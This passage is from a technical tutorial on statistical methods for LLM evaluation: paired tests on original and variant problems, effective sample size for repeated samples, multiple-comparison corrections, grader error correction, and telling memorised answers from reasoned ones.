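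Multiplying the chances assumes that the tests are independent for any given origin of the answer. Suppose the model fails a second variant, with the same chances as before. If the two failures are independent, the probability of reasoning falls from 8% to 1%. But if both variants contain the same confusing phrase, so that a model that fails one always fails the other, the probability stays at 8%. Similarly, a tester who treated ten stable batches as ten independent tests would raise the odds of memory over reasoning from 1.06 to 1.7, even if the later batches were certain to match the first and so added no evidence.

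The result also depends on the chances used. If the variant is hard enough that a reasoning model solves it only 60% of the time, a failure leaves a 26% probability that the model was reasoning, instead of 8%. A tester can estimate these chances from answers of known origin, such as the planted ones in the previous section, and should try a range of values to see whether the verdict changes.

Radha and Goktas (2025), in *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, moved the correct option to different positions in multiple-choice science questions. They used GPT-4o mini's answers to estimate the mix of reasoning, memorisation and guessing behind its behaviour on each question. Their method associates reasoning with answers that don't depend on the correct option's position. But a model that has memorised the text of the correct option could find it in any position, so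 some of what they call reasoning may be memorisation.

### Comparing originals with their variants

A tester may want a verdict on a whole benchmark instead of one answer. Suppose a model attempts 200 original problems and one variant of each, with these invented results:

| | Variant solved | Variant failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 100 | 46 |
| Original failed | 14 | 40 |

The model solves 146 originals (73%) and 114 variants (57%), a gap of 16 percentage points. McNemar's test, described earlier, uses only the 60 pairs with different results. If $b$ is the number of pairs where the model solves only the original, and $c$ the number where it solves only the variant, the test statistic is

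$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(46-14)^2}{46+14} \approx 17.$$

If originals and variants were equally hard for the model, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of tests, and a split at least as uneven as 46 to 14 would occur in about one test in 24,000.

The size of the gap matters as well. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{60-32^2/200}}{200} \approx 3.7\%.$$

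A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the gap is 16 points, plus or minus about 7. If the tester had treated the originals and variants as unrelated sets, the margin would have been about 9 points. Pairing them narrows the margin because some problems are hard in both versions, and this shared difficulty cancels out.

When few pairs differ, the tester should calculate the probability exactly. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) gives about 25 differing pairs as the minimum for the usual approximation. For example, if 10 pairs differ and split 8 to 2, the formula above gives a p-value of about 0.06, while the exact calculation gives 0.11.

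Paired tests also work with paraphrases. *PaCoST* (2024) compares a model's confidence in its answers to original and reworded questions. *SPENCE* (2026) ranks the paraphrases of each question by how much their grammar differs from the original, and checks whether accuracy falls as the difference grows. Both methods mainly detect dependence on wording.

A significant gap is evidence about the set of problems, not about each one. The model solved 46 problems only in their original form, but some of its failures on the variants will be ordinary slips. If slips are equally common on originals and variants, they might explain 14 of the 46, and the test can't show which 32 remain. Some of those variants may also be harder than the originals. The model solved both forms of another 100 problems, but this doesn't show that it reasoned out every answer, because it may have recalled some originals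 and calculated their variants.

The tester needs several samples of both versions to judge one problem. If the model answered the original correctly ten times out of ten and the variant zero times out of ten, that would show a real difference for that problem, although the variant might still be harder.

### Repeated samples are not new questions

A thousand replies to 100 questions contain much less information than single replies to a thousand questions. A model that gets one sample of a question right will probably get the next one right too. If the correlation between samples of the same question is $\rho$, then $K$ samples of each of $n$ questions are worth about

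$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With 100 questions, ten samples each and a correlation of 0.6, this is 1,000 / 6.4, or about 156. Even 100 samples per question would raise it only to 166, because the limit is 100 / 0.6, or 167.

Correlations can be higher than this. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven open models judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, with ten judgements of each answer. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Across all the paper's settings, treating the ten as independent would typically make the standard error 2.7 times too small.

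The earlier calculation for a run of correct answers to one prompt still holds, because each new session is an independent draw if the tester only wants to know how often the model fails on that prompt. The correlation matters when the tester uses the replies to estimate how the model does on questions in general. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across a wider population of similar ones, Executive Gov reports.

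Paraphrases and translations of a question are related, just as repeated samples are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes one remedy, the *cluster bootstrap*. It draws whole questions at random, with replacement, keeping all the samples and wordings of each question together, and recalculates the result for each new set. The middle 95% of the results from a few thousand rounds form the confidence interval.

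### Dividing the budget

A tester with 1,000 requests has to divide them between questions, wordings and samples. If accuracy varies between questions with variance $\sigma_q^2$, between wordings of a question with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and between samples of a wording with variance $\sigma_s^2$, the variance of the average score is

$$V = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{QW} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{QWS},$$

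where $Q$ is the number of questions, $W$ the number of wordings per question and $S$ the number of samples per wording. The table uses invented variances of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.06.

| Questions | Wordings of each | Samples of each wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 points |

For an average over many questions, new questions help most, and new wordings help more than new samples. But good questions take time to write, and a small benchmark may have no more, so extra samples are then worthwhile up to a point. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the samples per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference between two models that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that when researchers compare models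 on the same questions, the random variation between answers is larger than the variation between questions on most benchmarks. Averaging several answers per question can therefore help a lot in these paired comparisons.

Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for asking repeatedly. Miller describes true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right at temperature 1 ranges evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. With one answer per question, the variance is the same at both temperatures. But two-thirds of the variance at temperature 1 comes from sampling, and the tester can reduce that part by asking again. At temperature zero, all of it comes from differences between the questions, so asking again doesn't help.

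A tester can sample some questions more often than others. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, estimated a model's average score over five runs of each of 880 programming tasks, using only 1,100 runs. They ran every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the two runs of a task rarely disagree, the skipped runs would probably have agreed too, so the confidence interval can be narrower. In 15 of 16 model configurations, their intervals were narrower on average than those from choosing runs at random, by a median of 30.6%.

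Other methods set the number of samples as results come in. The method in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) stops sampling a question once the estimate is precise enough. In tests with 200 questions and ten planned rounds, this cut the number of trials by 57–97% and led to equivalent overall conclusions. *Position*, which discusses basing AI evaluations on a theory of capability, recommends running a short pilot, then sampling each question in proportion to the standard deviation of its scores. A question the model gets right half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one it gets right 90% of the time has 0.3, so the first would get five samples for every three given to the second.

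These rules need adjusting when the aim is to find an answer's origin. If all ten replies are 369, a rule based on variation will stop sampling, although memory and reasoning are still about equally likely. The tester should stop repeating that prompt but use the saved requests on variants. With 60 requests for one answer, a reasonable split is ten samples of the original, five of each of four paraphrases, and five of each of six variants.

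### False alarms from many comparisons

Even if a model has memorised nothing, 20 independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 needs a p-value below 0.0025. *MathConstruct* (2025) tested 12 models. One of them, o1-mini, scored 4.0 ± 3.6 points higher on a set of mathematics problems than on reworded versions. The difference was significant by itself, but not after the Bonferroni correction.

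Bonferroni's correction becomes very strict when a tester checks each of 200 questions separately. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the questions it flags. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05,$$

and flags the questions with the $k$ smallest values. If this flags 40 questions, about two of them may be false alarms.

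Either method has to include every comparison the tester made, not just the ones in the final report. It also helps to choose one main comparison in advance. *FutureBench* (2026), which studies how models handle passages that conflict with their knowledge, names a single primary test and labels all the others exploratory.

### Errors in grading

A program can check whether the answer to the pencil problem is 393, but longer answers need a person or another language model to grade them. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader accepted 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, while human graders accepted 72.0%. In most of the disagreements, the AI grader had rejected the answer, for example because it left out some detail.

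Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for such errors with a formula from medical testing. If the grader accepts a share $\hat p$ of the answers, recognises correct answers with probability $q_1$ and rejects incorrect ones with probability $q_0$, the estimated accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Judged against the human grades, the legal grader recognised 85% of correct answers and rejected 97% of incorrect ones. With the unrounded figures, the formula gives 72%, as it should, because both error rates come from the same answers. In a real test, the tester would estimate these rates from a separate sample graded by people. In one case Lee and colleagues describe, with a less accurate grader, that sample needs about 200 examples to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points.

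If the grader makes errors at the same rates on originals and variants, the measured gap between them shrinks. At the legal grader's error rates, a true gap of 16 points would be measured as 13. Error rates that differ between the two versions are more serious. A grader that has memorised 369 might accept it as the answer to the 18-box variant, hiding the best evidence that the other model recalled it. Giving the grader the correct answer makes this less likely.

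Adding AI graders helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine graders from seven model families were worth only about two independent ones. The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) finds that, in two applications, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that allowed for such choices.

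### Setting thresholds on separate cases

A test that produces a score, such as semantic entropy or peakedness, needs a threshold before it can flag an answer. If the tester tries many thresholds on the same cases and reports the best result, the test will look more accurate than it is. The tester should choose the threshold on one group of cases with known origins and measure the error rate on another. All versions of a question should go in the same group, because otherwise the error rate will be measured partly on questions that were used to choose the threshold.

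Both groups should also resemble the answers the tester wants to judge. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, trained detectors of wrong answers in programming, mathematics and medicine. Some also worked in another field, but a detector that transferred well in one direction didn't always transfer well in the other. The tester therefore needs a new check for each new field, and also for each new model or temperature.

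### From patterns to likely origins

A tester should decide in advance how probable an origin must be before naming it. If the threshold is 90%, the 68% probability of memory in the example above leaves the origin undetermined. The tester should then ask a question for which the leading explanation and its main rival predict different answers.

Some results point to more than one origin. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, models that answered without new written reasoning still gave the original answer about 30% of the time after the numbers had changed. They did so less often with new reasoning, as in the sixth row of the table.

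| Pattern of results | Likeliest origin | Main rival explanation | Next query to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer changes between samples of the same prompt | Made up | The question is ambiguous, or the model makes slips in its reasoning | State the question more precisely, and look for slips in the wrong answers |
| The answer is stable for each wording but differs between wordings | Made up | The model has stored the fact but can't always recall it | Offer several options, or supply the text that leads up to the fact |
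| The answer survives rewording, and the model repeats it for variants | Memorised | A slip happens to give the old answer | Send more variants, with correct answers far from the old one |
| The answer survives rewording, and the model solves the variants | Reasoned | The model has stored the variants too | Draw new numbers, and change a condition so that the old method fails |
| A false answer survives rewording | Memorised falsehood | The model reasons from a wrong meaning or confuses similar names | Supply the definition or the missing fact, and ask again |
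| Without written reasoning, the model solves only the original; with it, the model solves both versions | Memorised answer in a model that can also calculate | The variant is harder to calculate silently | Compare unseen problems with their own variants, without written reasoning |
| The model completes the question word for word and solves the variants | Reasoned answer to a question it has seen | The model recalls the original answer and calculates only the variants | Ask for immediate answers to the original and the variants |
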